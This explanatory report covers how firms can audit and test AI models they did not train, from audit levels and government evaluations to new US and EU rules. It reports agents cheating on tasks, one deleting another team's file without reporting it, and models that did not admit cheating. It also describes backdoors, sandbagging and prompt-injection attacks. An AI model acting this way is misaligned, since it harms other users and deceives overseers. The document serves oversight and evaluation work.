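# Audits and internal reviews of third-party AI models: what they can verify and how firms can use them

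## Third-party AI models and what it means to audit one

A third-party AI model is a model that a firm uses but did not train. The most familiar are large language models, which learn from huge collections of text and can then write, summarise, program or operate other software. These models store what they have learned in their weights, which are often billions of numbers. No engineer can tell how a model will behave by reading its weights, as one might by reading a program's source code, so a firm has to test the model or rely on someone else's tests. The adopter is the firm that uses the model and is responsible for the results. The supplier is whoever provides the model, which may be its developer, a hosting company or a software vendor.

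Many firms know little about the AI they have bought. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports a survey of about 100 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Third-party AI was used in more than half of the systems that firms rated as highly material, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). Only 24% of firms said they understood those systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). The sample is small, and the answers are self-reported.

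The company that sells an AI model may not have trained it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to map a network of about 9,700 organisations, but it misses private deals.

### How a model enters a firm

The quickest way to adopt a third-party model is to use a hosted one, which runs on the supplier's machines. The adopter's software sends it queries over a network, and the adopter usually pays by the amount of text processed. Several sellers may offer the same model. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) lists the developer's own interface, cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock, aggregators such as OpenRouter that resell hundreds of models, and relays that pass on a developer's service under an unrelated address. In most tools, one setting switches between sellers, so a programmer can change who handles the firm's data by editing one line.

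The adopter of a hosted model sees only its own inputs and the model's outputs. The developer keeps the training data, architecture and weights, as Manoles (2026) points out for banks in *Managing AI models' opacity and risk management challenges*. The adopter can test the model by sending more queries (auditors call this black-box access) and can change its own instructions and settings, but only the supplier can change the model itself. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes what the customer cannot control: which version a model's name currently points to, which of several sub-models a router picks for a given query, which safety filters apply, and when the supplier retires a model.

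The supplier can also cut the customer off. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reports that Belo, an Argentine financial start-up, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. The loss disrupted service for more than 60 accounts, and the firm's only recourse was an online form. A private instance, a copy that the supplier sets aside for one customer, removes some of the uncertainty. Its version does not change unexpectedly, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments deciding whether to buy or build a model. Renting a private instance does not by itself let the customer inspect the weights.

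Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's weights. An adopter with its own copy can repeat a test on the same model a year later, inspect the weights and the model's internal activity (white-box access), and train the model further on its own data. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) explains that licences often allow all this, as well as commercial use. It also notes that few developers publish their full training data, so adopters can inspect the model but usually not everything it was trained on. It adds that OpenAI, Google and xAI had released weights only for older or lighter models, so a firm that wants the weights may have to accept a weaker model.

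A firm that holds the model file is also exposed to anything harmful in it. In joint guidance published as NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, cyber-security agencies from several countries warn that attackers hide malicious code in model files, where it runs as soon as someone loads them. The agencies also warn of backdoors, which are behaviours planted in a model that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. A firm can avoid much of the risk from malicious code by choosing file formats that cannot carry executable code, but no file format protects against a backdoor, because it is in the model's weights.

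Open-weight models hosted for a fee by companies such as Together AI and Groq are an in-between case. An adopter can download and study the published weights, but the copy that answers its queries runs on the host's machines, and the adopter can examine that copy only by sending queries and reading the replies.

Adopters usually see least of a model when it comes inside purchased software, such as a customer-service package or a recruitment tool. Buyers may not know which model the software uses or whether the vendor has recently changed it. They can test the model only through the product's own interface and change only the settings that the vendor exposes. *AI Exchange Platforms* (2025) found that some commercial vendors' licences treat models like other software, which customers may not alter or reverse-engineer. The agencies advise buyers to require an AI bill of materials, a list of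 the components inside the product, so that they at least know whose model they depend on.

The last route is to use a model that somebody adapted from another. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it was made by further training another model's weights, merging them with a third model's, or quantising them (storing the numbers at lower precision, so that the model runs on cheaper machines). Such models are common on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models there and describes one IBM language model with 146 descendants. Eighteen came directly from IBM's original, five of them by further training and the rest by quantising.

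An adopter who downloads one of the 146 can test and retrain it like any other open-weight model, but often cannot trace its lineage. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that more than half of the models on Hugging Face had no documentation and fewer than 30% named their parent. The adopter could learn something about the descendant from an audit of IBM's original, but how much depends on what changes others made in between, which they may not have recorded.

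### Five activities that people call auditing

People in this field use "audit" loosely, so it helps to define related terms. An insurer, for example, might want a hosted model to read claim letters.

An evaluation is a measurement, such as counting how many of 500 programming problems a model solves. *Audit Cards* (2025) treats the evaluation as the test run within an audit. An evaluation alone does not establish whether the result is good enough, or for what purpose.

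Validation tests whether the model performs as needed in the adopter's intended use. Our insurer would run 2,000 of its own past letters through the model and compare the output with what its clerks recorded. In an internal model review, staff who neither chose nor built the application do this testing and decide whether to approve it. Banks already review their credit models this way.

An audit is a structured check of claims about a model or its supplier against evidence, and it ends in a reported finding. If a supplier says it deletes customers' queries after thirty days, an auditor would read the deletion logs, interview the engineers, look for copies in the backups and report whether the claim holds. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the word in much the same way, but also allows an audit to check a company against an outside standard.

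Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that something meets set criteria. *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* (2024) takes this definition from the international standard ISO/IEC 17000. Malta built an early certification scheme for AI systems. According to *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an auditor first checked that the system worked correctly and that its code matched the description its makers had filed. Later audits used data from live operation. Every material change required a new audit, and certification had to be renewed every two years.

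Monitoring takes place after the model is in use. The insurer might rerun the same 200 letters every Monday and investigate whenever the answers change. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that tests before deployment cannot replace monitoring, because the data change, users change their habits in response to the system, and people find uses that nobody planned for.

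Not everyone defines these terms this way. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, use "audit" only for a check of outcomes, mostly after deployment, and "assurance" when the assessor also examines how people designed and built the system. They tried their method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing, interviewing the people involved as well as examining the systems. Usage also varies on who counts as an outsider. An external review is an assessment by a body that is neither the supplier nor the adopter, but this definition doesn't specify who pays. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses "third-party auditor" only for an auditor whom the audited organisation did not hire. An adopter who reads the phrase in a supplier's brochure should ask which meaning the supplier intends.

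### What an audit finding contains

A usable finding includes a claim, the evidence for it, the scope that the auditor tested, and a date. A finding for the insurer might read, "The March version of this model extracted the correct policy number from 1,940 of 2,000 English-language claim letters, in tests through the supplier's public interface between 10 and 12 April." The scope keeps a manager from assuming that the result covers letters in Polish, and the date helps readers tell whether it still applies.

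The date of an audit matters more for an AI model than for most products. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want findings to lapse automatically when those conditions fail. They also borrow the term "expectations gap" from financial auditing, where it describes the public's belief that an audit guarantees more than the auditor agreed to check, such as the absence of fraud.

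An audit's result can depend on how the claim it tests is worded. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, a tool American courts have used to predict reoffending, had a higher false alarm rate for Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool met a different standard of fairness, under which a given score should mean the same risk for every group. Vadlamani and colleagues use the dispute to show that two analyses of the same data can reach opposite conclusions when nobody has agreed on the criterion beforehand.

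Most of what an adopter might want checked falls under six headings.

| Claim | Example | Evidence that bears on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which model it is | The service runs the March version | A file fingerprint for a download; the supplier's records or comparisons of output for a hosted model |
| How well it does a task | It finds the policy number in 97% of letters | A sample of the adopter's own letters with known answers |
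| How often it errs | It invents a payment term in fewer than 1 in 200 summaries | A larger sample, which people check by hand |
| How well its safeguards resist attack | It does not reveal other customers' data to an attacker | Skilled people trying to break it, with a stated budget of time and tools |
| That it never does a certain thing | It contains no backdoor | Failed searches, which never amount to proof |
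| That the supplier follows its procedures | It runs safety tests before every release | Records, interviews and site visits |

The claim about procedures stands apart in that no amount of querying the model will settle it. Somebody has to look at the company.

The claim that a model never does something is the hardest to support, because no finite number of tests can rule out a counterexample. If a model misbehaves at random once in 50,000 queries, a test of 10,000 queries will find nothing wrong about four times in five. A backdoor is even harder to find, because its trigger may be a phrase that no tester would think to type. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) notes that when an open-weight model has been retrained to remove unwanted behaviour, success on the behaviours tested does not show that every hidden backdoor is gone.

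### The model and the application around it

Sometimes the adopter can replace a claim of absence with one that it can check. For example, it is close to impossible to prove that the model will never try to make an unauthorised payment, but an engineer can confirm in an afternoon that the application has no access to the payment system. The application is everything the adopter puts around the model: the standing instructions the model receives with each query, the data it can look up, the tools it can operate, and the permissions those tools carry.

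The same model can be harmless in one application and dangerous in another. If our insurer uses it to draft summaries that a clerk reads, the clerk spends a minute correcting a wrong figure, but if the insurer lets it approve claims, the same error leads to a wrong payment. The fault may also lie outside the model, for instance in a database search that retrieves another customer's file, and testing the model alone would miss it. The EU's AI Act distinguishes between a general-purpose AI model and the system that results when someone integrates it into a product.

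Research on responsible AI focuses far more on models than on full systems. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which 57.3% of proposed measures target the model and 3% target the full system. In their own search, they narrowed 4,259 documents on auditing to 58 that focus on how components are joined. Nearly two-thirds of those 58 propose or discuss a method without applying an existing one. They contrast this with aerospace, where the rule is to test at the level where a fault would occur, so a fault of the whole system requires a test of the whole system.

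Some of the work therefore falls to the adopter, and no supplier can do it instead. An auditor who examines a model at the developer's offices has not seen the insurer's instructions, database or permissions. Brundage and colleagues favour auditing developers, but they also want assessments of particular deployments. They add that an audit of the downstream firm is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model.

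Opinions differ on how an adopter should split its effort. Some favour relying on independent audits, because outside specialists with privileged access can examine things that no customer could. Others favour the adopter's own tests, because only the adopter knows the task, the data and the consequences of a mistake. A third view is that adopters should restrict or isolate any model that testing cannot clear, since neither auditors nor adopters can rule out the worst behaviour.

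Four questions are in dispute. How much can anyone verify with the access that suppliers grant? Can tests find behaviour that a model hides or rarely shows? Is the model that the auditor examined the same one the firm is now using? Are external auditors independent enough to report bad news, and does anyone change a decision when they do?

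## The case for relying on independent external audits

Our insurer could run thousands of claim letters through a hosted model and still not know how the developer trained it, what it can do with its safety filters off, or whether anyone at the developer objected to its release. To find out, the insurer would need specialists it doesn't employ and records that suppliers don't show to ordinary customers. People who favour external audits conclude that an independent body should do this work once, thoroughly, and that thousands of buyers should rely on the result, as investors rely on audited accounts.

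Brundage and colleagues argue that a shared assessment saves firms from having to evaluate frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) on their own, which most helps firms with little AI expertise. They estimate that the lightest audit they propose would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000. No insurer would pay that to vet a tool that reads letters, but split among a thousand customers, the cost is at most $600 each.

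Advocates of external audits also expect them to help buyers identify careful developers. These developers spend more on safety than careless ones, but both can publish the same assurances, and buyers who can't tell them apart have no reason to pay more for the safer model. Audits could also help firms legally. Courts have not settled how much care a firm owes when it adopts a model, so a decision that looks reasonable today may look negligent after an accident. An audit would document that the firm had relied on a recognised outside assessment. Insurers, some of whom exclude AI-related harm, could offer better terms to firms that build on audited models.

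An external audit can find problems that users could hardly notice themselves. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI auditors, describes how American Airlines extended its flight-booking software to other airlines in the 1980s. An audit found that the software put American's own flights at the top of every search, even when they were longer or more expensive.

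### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the developer as a whole. They argue that an accurate audit of the flagship model alone could still mislead, because the developer may be running something riskier elsewhere, such as an internal tool with wider permissions. Auditors would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Each audit would carry one of four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much the auditors checked for themselves and how much they took on trust.

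| Level | Duration and rough cost | What the auditors examine | What they can still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, through queries, with safety filters on and off; selected documents; interviews with key staff | Abilities that only skilled prompting brings out; practice that departs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
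| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Part of the model's internal workings; samples of training and testing logs; release decisions; past incidents; staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All weights and training data; internal messages about safety; anything else they ask for | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
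| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and tests of the hardware | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

At level 1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities such as writing working attack code, spend a limited time trying to break the safeguards, and read the developer's policies. They might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A buyer could infer that the model has none of the glaring faults that standard tests reveal, but could infer very little about the developer. The buyer should also expect the finding to go out of date quickly.

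At level 2, auditors no longer rely on the developer's word for most things. They repeat a sample of the developer's own tests and ask staff whether people really follow the written release procedure. They use their partial access to the model's internals to look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. They also check that the model they examined matches the one on sale. A buyer could then infer that the developer had not cherry-picked its results, at least in the areas sampled, which would make the test scores that suppliers already publish much better evidence.

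A buyer could treat a level 3 finding as very probably true. It would also be current, since the auditors stay for years and the certification lapses when something important changes. Someone other than the developer would pay the auditors. Level 4 draws on arms-control inspection and is for readers who assume the developer is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, so few commercial buyers would need it.

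Most of this scheme does not exist yet. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues counted a review by the evaluation non-profit METR among the first level 1 audits. It examined Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. They expected level 2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, and they called level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible for now. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as the next goal for the leading developers. They support the scheme mostly with analogies to finance, aviation and food safety, so buyers have no figures on how much more a level 2 audit catches than a level 1 audit. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits.

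### What a buyer can consult today

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, publishes evaluations that any firm can read for free. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. Z.ai had said the model's coding ability was roughly between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI compared the model with leading American models and with DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model.

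| Test (score in %) | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software bugs (public) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting a program in another language (private) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench: turning known flaws into attacks (public) | 21.4 | none | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
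| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions (public) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.8 on the science questions and trails it by 12 points on the public coding test. The gap is 19 points on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published. CAISI also reports that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished coding test of its own. Models can learn the answers to public tests during training, so the private results are better evidence, and they count against Z.ai's claim. Few adopters could have run this check, because it requires an unpublished test and hardware that can run a very large model.

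CAISI also tested whether an attacker could hijack GLM-5.2 by planting instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents it reads. This risk matters to insurers because anyone can send them a letter containing such instructions. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI's software searched for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. GLM-5.2 also refused none of ten tasks that involved helping attackers build software exploits.

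CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and ran them on its own cloud servers, but queried the American models through hosted services. It warns that results could differ on Z.ai's service or another host, especially for security and safeguards. The report is therefore most useful to an adopter who downloads the same weights.

An earlier evaluation shows that results can depend heavily on the exact model version and the language of the test. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, alongside three DeepSeek models. On a set of hacking problems called Cybench, Kimi and DeepSeek V3.1 both scored 40.0%, compared with 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5. On SWE-Bench Verified, DeepSeek R1 scored 25.4%, while R1-0528, an update whose name differs only by a date, scored 44.6%. If a contract lists only "DeepSeek R1", the buyer doesn't know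 which of the two they will get. CAISI also asked politically sensitive questions in four languages. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, so a firm that serves Chinese-speaking customers would learn little from an English test.

Government evaluators can also work fast. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, came out a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The main exercise was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. The assessment also gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4% in CAISI's report earlier that month, without explaining the change.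 Buyers shouldn't give much weight to a gap of two or three points between reports.

Some outside evidence covers how models behave. Gray Swan, a security start-up, runs its own tests on new models and keeps the test items private. Buyers have been able to consult the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* since 1 December 2026. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often agents (models that use tools to carry out a task in many steps) cheat on ordinary work. The score is the percentage of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

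OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* ("OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents engage in fraud far less than competitors", 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but two closed models, Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%), were worse. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%, so the supplier's name is a poor guide to how a model will behave.

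The averages can hide frequent cheating on a single scenario. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one of 25 scenarios and never on the others would score 0.8%, but a firm whose work resembled that scenario would have a serious problem. The choice of tasks also matters. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cyber-security tasks in July and all five cheated. Most of them did not admit it when asked.

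It is less certain whether small-scale cheating predicts worse behaviour. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) quotes the view that it does. InternetUA cites research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

CAISI and Gray Swan test models but do not review the supplier's procedures. For evidence about procedures, a buyer is most likely to see a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems. The standard requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. A certification body reads the records and interviews staff, usually on a three-year cycle with yearly visits in between. ISO/IEC 27001 works the same way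 for information security.

A buyer can infer from such a certificate that the supplier has procedures and that inspectors saw evidence of people following them. The certificate contains no error rate or finding about any model. A supplier could hold one and still sell a model that cheats in half its runs, as long as the supplier had assessed and documented the risk as the standard requires. A certificate may also cover only some of a company's products or offices, so the buyer should read the scope statement.

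### California's rules for auditors

California has begun to set rules for AI auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, one creating a class of state-designated auditors and the other a public register.

*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can become an "independent verification organization". A company, university, non-profit or individual may apply. Applicants must show that they have the technical staff to assess an AI system's risks and that the companies they assess don't control them. Those companies may pay them at market rates if the fee doesn't depend on the result.

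SB 813 sets no safety standard for models. The June 2026 version of the bill would have had a state commission write two standards, a minimum for legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final law contains neither. Auditors applying for designation propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency judges the applicants. Designation will mean that the state considers an auditor competent, but buyers will still have to read the audit report to learn what the auditor tested the model against.

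The other law, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), is stricter about who may conduct audits. The agency must open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct "covered" audits. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a test of how well a model reads letters appears not to count. Registered auditors must avoid financial ties that would impair their judgement, and they may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. The public will be able to report misconduct.

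Audits remain voluntary under SB 813, which doesn't require one to develop, deploy or operate AI in California. The law does give firms a modest legal incentive to get one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the law counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. This applies to firms that use AI as well as those that develop it, so adopters would get part of the legal protection that Brundage and colleagues hope for.

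Virginia's governor had already approved a law on independent verification organisations in April, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she sees California's laws as a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected.

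### Federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress, would make outside checks compulsory. Its sponsors include Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) dates it to 23 July. They drew it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

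The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set audit requirements for developers of the most heavily trained models according to the developer's size. A developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and taken in more than $50 million, would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. It would also have to hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the plan, though a developer with a lax plan could pass. For developers with more than $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue, a federally licensed verification organisation would also judge whether the plan, governance and safeguards are adequate. The organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to fall short, unless it had reported the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it.

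The bill defines catastrophic risk as a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An insurer would learn from such an audit whether its supplier guards against disasters on this scale, but not whether the model misreads claim letters.

Some of the companies that would face these audits support them. OpenAI has endorsed mandatory third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in June. The California committee quotes him calling for mandatory outside tests that cover cyber-security, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and that could block a release.

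The bill's prospects are unclear. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September but none had reached the House floor. A federal law might also displace state laws. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

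### What a general audit leaves to the adopter

Brundage and colleagues accept that even a perfect audit of the developer would leave the buyer with work to do. Their proposal excludes firms that merely deploy other companies' models, and they say only part of it suits open-weight models. They also warn that safe components can form an unsafe system. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm once software lets it chain many actions. Giving an audited model a new tool or loosening a filter can change how it behaves, even if the model itself stays the same.

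They therefore want industry-specific risk management in addition to the audit. Suppose our insurer buys a model with an excellent level 2 report and connects it to its claims system. The report could be entirely accurate, and the model could still misread the date of loss on one in thirty handwritten letters, because the auditors never saw those letters.

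## The case for testing by the firm that will use the model

The insurer could have found the problem with handwritten dates in a few days by checking the model's answers against the dates its clerks had already recorded. People who want adopters to do their own testing base their argument on failures of this kind.

Supporters of testing by the adopting firm argue that risk depends on the use, so whoever judges it must know what the firm plans to do with the model, what the firm's letters look like, what harm a mistake would do and how soon anyone would notice. The firm knows these things or can find them out, but a supplier with thousands of customers can't.

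The adopter also answers for the results of using the model. If an insurer wrongly rejects a claim, the policyholder will complain to the insurer, whatever an audit report said about the model. The adopter can repeat its tests whenever it likes, which is useful when suppliers change hosted models without notice. On this view, an audit can help a firm choose which models to try, but the firm should decide whether to use one based on its own results.

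### How banks review the models they buy

Banks have worked this way for years. They use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, estimate losses and spot fraud, and they buy many of these models from vendors. From 2011, American banks followed a supervisory letter called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

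The agencies also start with how a bank uses a model. They note that similar models at two banks may carry different risks, and that even an accurate model becomes risky if misapplied. A bank therefore rates each model by how much business depends on its output and what the output is for. If little depends on a model, the bank may only need to list it and check now and then whether that has changed. If a lot depends on it, the bank should validate it thoroughly, normally before first use. A bank that can't wait should limit the model's use or monitor it more closely until validation is done.

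Validation begins with conceptual soundness, or whether the model's design makes sense. For a credit model, the reviewer would ask why the developer chose the variables, what it assumed and which years of data it used. Where the theory is hard to examine, the agencies accept substitutes such as comparing the model with other models. Our insurer would need a substitute, since nobody can explain from a language model's weights why it reads a date correctly. The insurer could run a second model on the same letters and have a clerk check every letter where the two outputs differ.

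Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what actually happened. A bank might compare the number of borrowers who defaulted on loans it made three years ago with the number the model predicted. If the gap exceeds a limit the bank has set, the bank may adjust or rebuild the model. The insurer's comparison with its clerks' records is also outcomes analysis. Summaries are harder to test this way because the files contain no correct summary. A person has to read both the letter and the summary to see whether the model left something out.

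The agencies also expect ongoing monitoring, because a bank's products, customers and markets change. If the insurer starts selling pet insurance, it will receive vets' invoices, which its original test did not include.

The agencies also want "effective challenge", which they define as critical analysis by objective experts who assess a model's risk and get the model changed where necessary. These experts need enough knowledge to find faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the firm to make someone act. A firm can easily neglect standing, but a reviewer who finds the handwriting problem cannot protect policyholders without the power to delay the launch. The agencies care more about the rigour of the review than about where the reviewers sit in the organisation. The bank's internal auditors then check that the whole process works, without repeating the tests.

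In a separate section on vendors' models, the agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its code, data and methods, but they expect the bank to validate the product with its own staff or through an outside party. The bank should learn what it can about the model's design, development data and performance, and keep comparing the model's output with real results. If the bank customises the model, it should record and justify the changes and test them as part of the validation.

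### What the bank guidance leaves out

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas SR 11-7 applied to all banking organisations. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, says the old guidance was meant to counter the risk of using bad models, while the agencies now also recognise the risk of not using models.

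A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. A bank that wants to use a language model to read letters will therefore find no specific advice in the guidance, only a reminder that its general risk management should determine the controls. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the agencies would "in the near future" publish a request for information on banks' use of AI, including these two kinds. The request was still planned on 9 July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and it is unclear whether the agencies have issued it since.

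By June, examiners had begun asking banks about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists proposed guidance on third-party risk, which went out for comment on 11 September. The agencies have excluded agentic AI, but some state attorneys general want Congress to do the opposite, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026).

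In the autumn the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI, which it now calls "super intelligence" after an executive order. The OCC (2026) advises examiners to focus more on the consequences of failure than on how sophisticated the technology is. It notes that a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Riskier uses may call for more independent validation and closer human oversight. The framework extends much of the older approach to the new models, including testing, vendor risk and independent challenge, but as suggestions for examiners to apply with judgement.

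### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act will impose binding duties on firms that use high-risk AI, such as systems that rate people's credit or set prices for life and health insurance. The Act calls these firms deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, which reproduces the provision in full, a deployer must:

- use the system according to the supplier's instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it;
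- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative enough for the purpose;
- monitor the system, and stop using it and alert the supplier and the authorities if it appears to present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights;
- report serious incidents immediately;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them;
- tell workers before using such a system in the workplace, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them.

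Financial firms can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them.

Article 26 does not require a deployer to measure the system's accuracy on its own cases before switching it on. A hospital could follow the instructions, appoint a trained overseer and keep the logs without learning how often the model is wrong about its patients. Some deployers must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* lists these deployers as public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit ratings or to price life and health insurance. The assessment describes the intended use, the people affected, the risks and the planned safeguards, but a firm could complete it without testing the system.

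These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The change took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, they start on 2 August 2028.

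Older systems may be exempt for longer, because the Act will cover a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A firm could buy such a product in 2029 and have none of these duties, as long as the supplier first sold that type before the deadline and had not significantly changed its design since. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their systems comply.

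### The Epic sepsis model

One of the clearest examples of a local test contradicting a vendor comes from American hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

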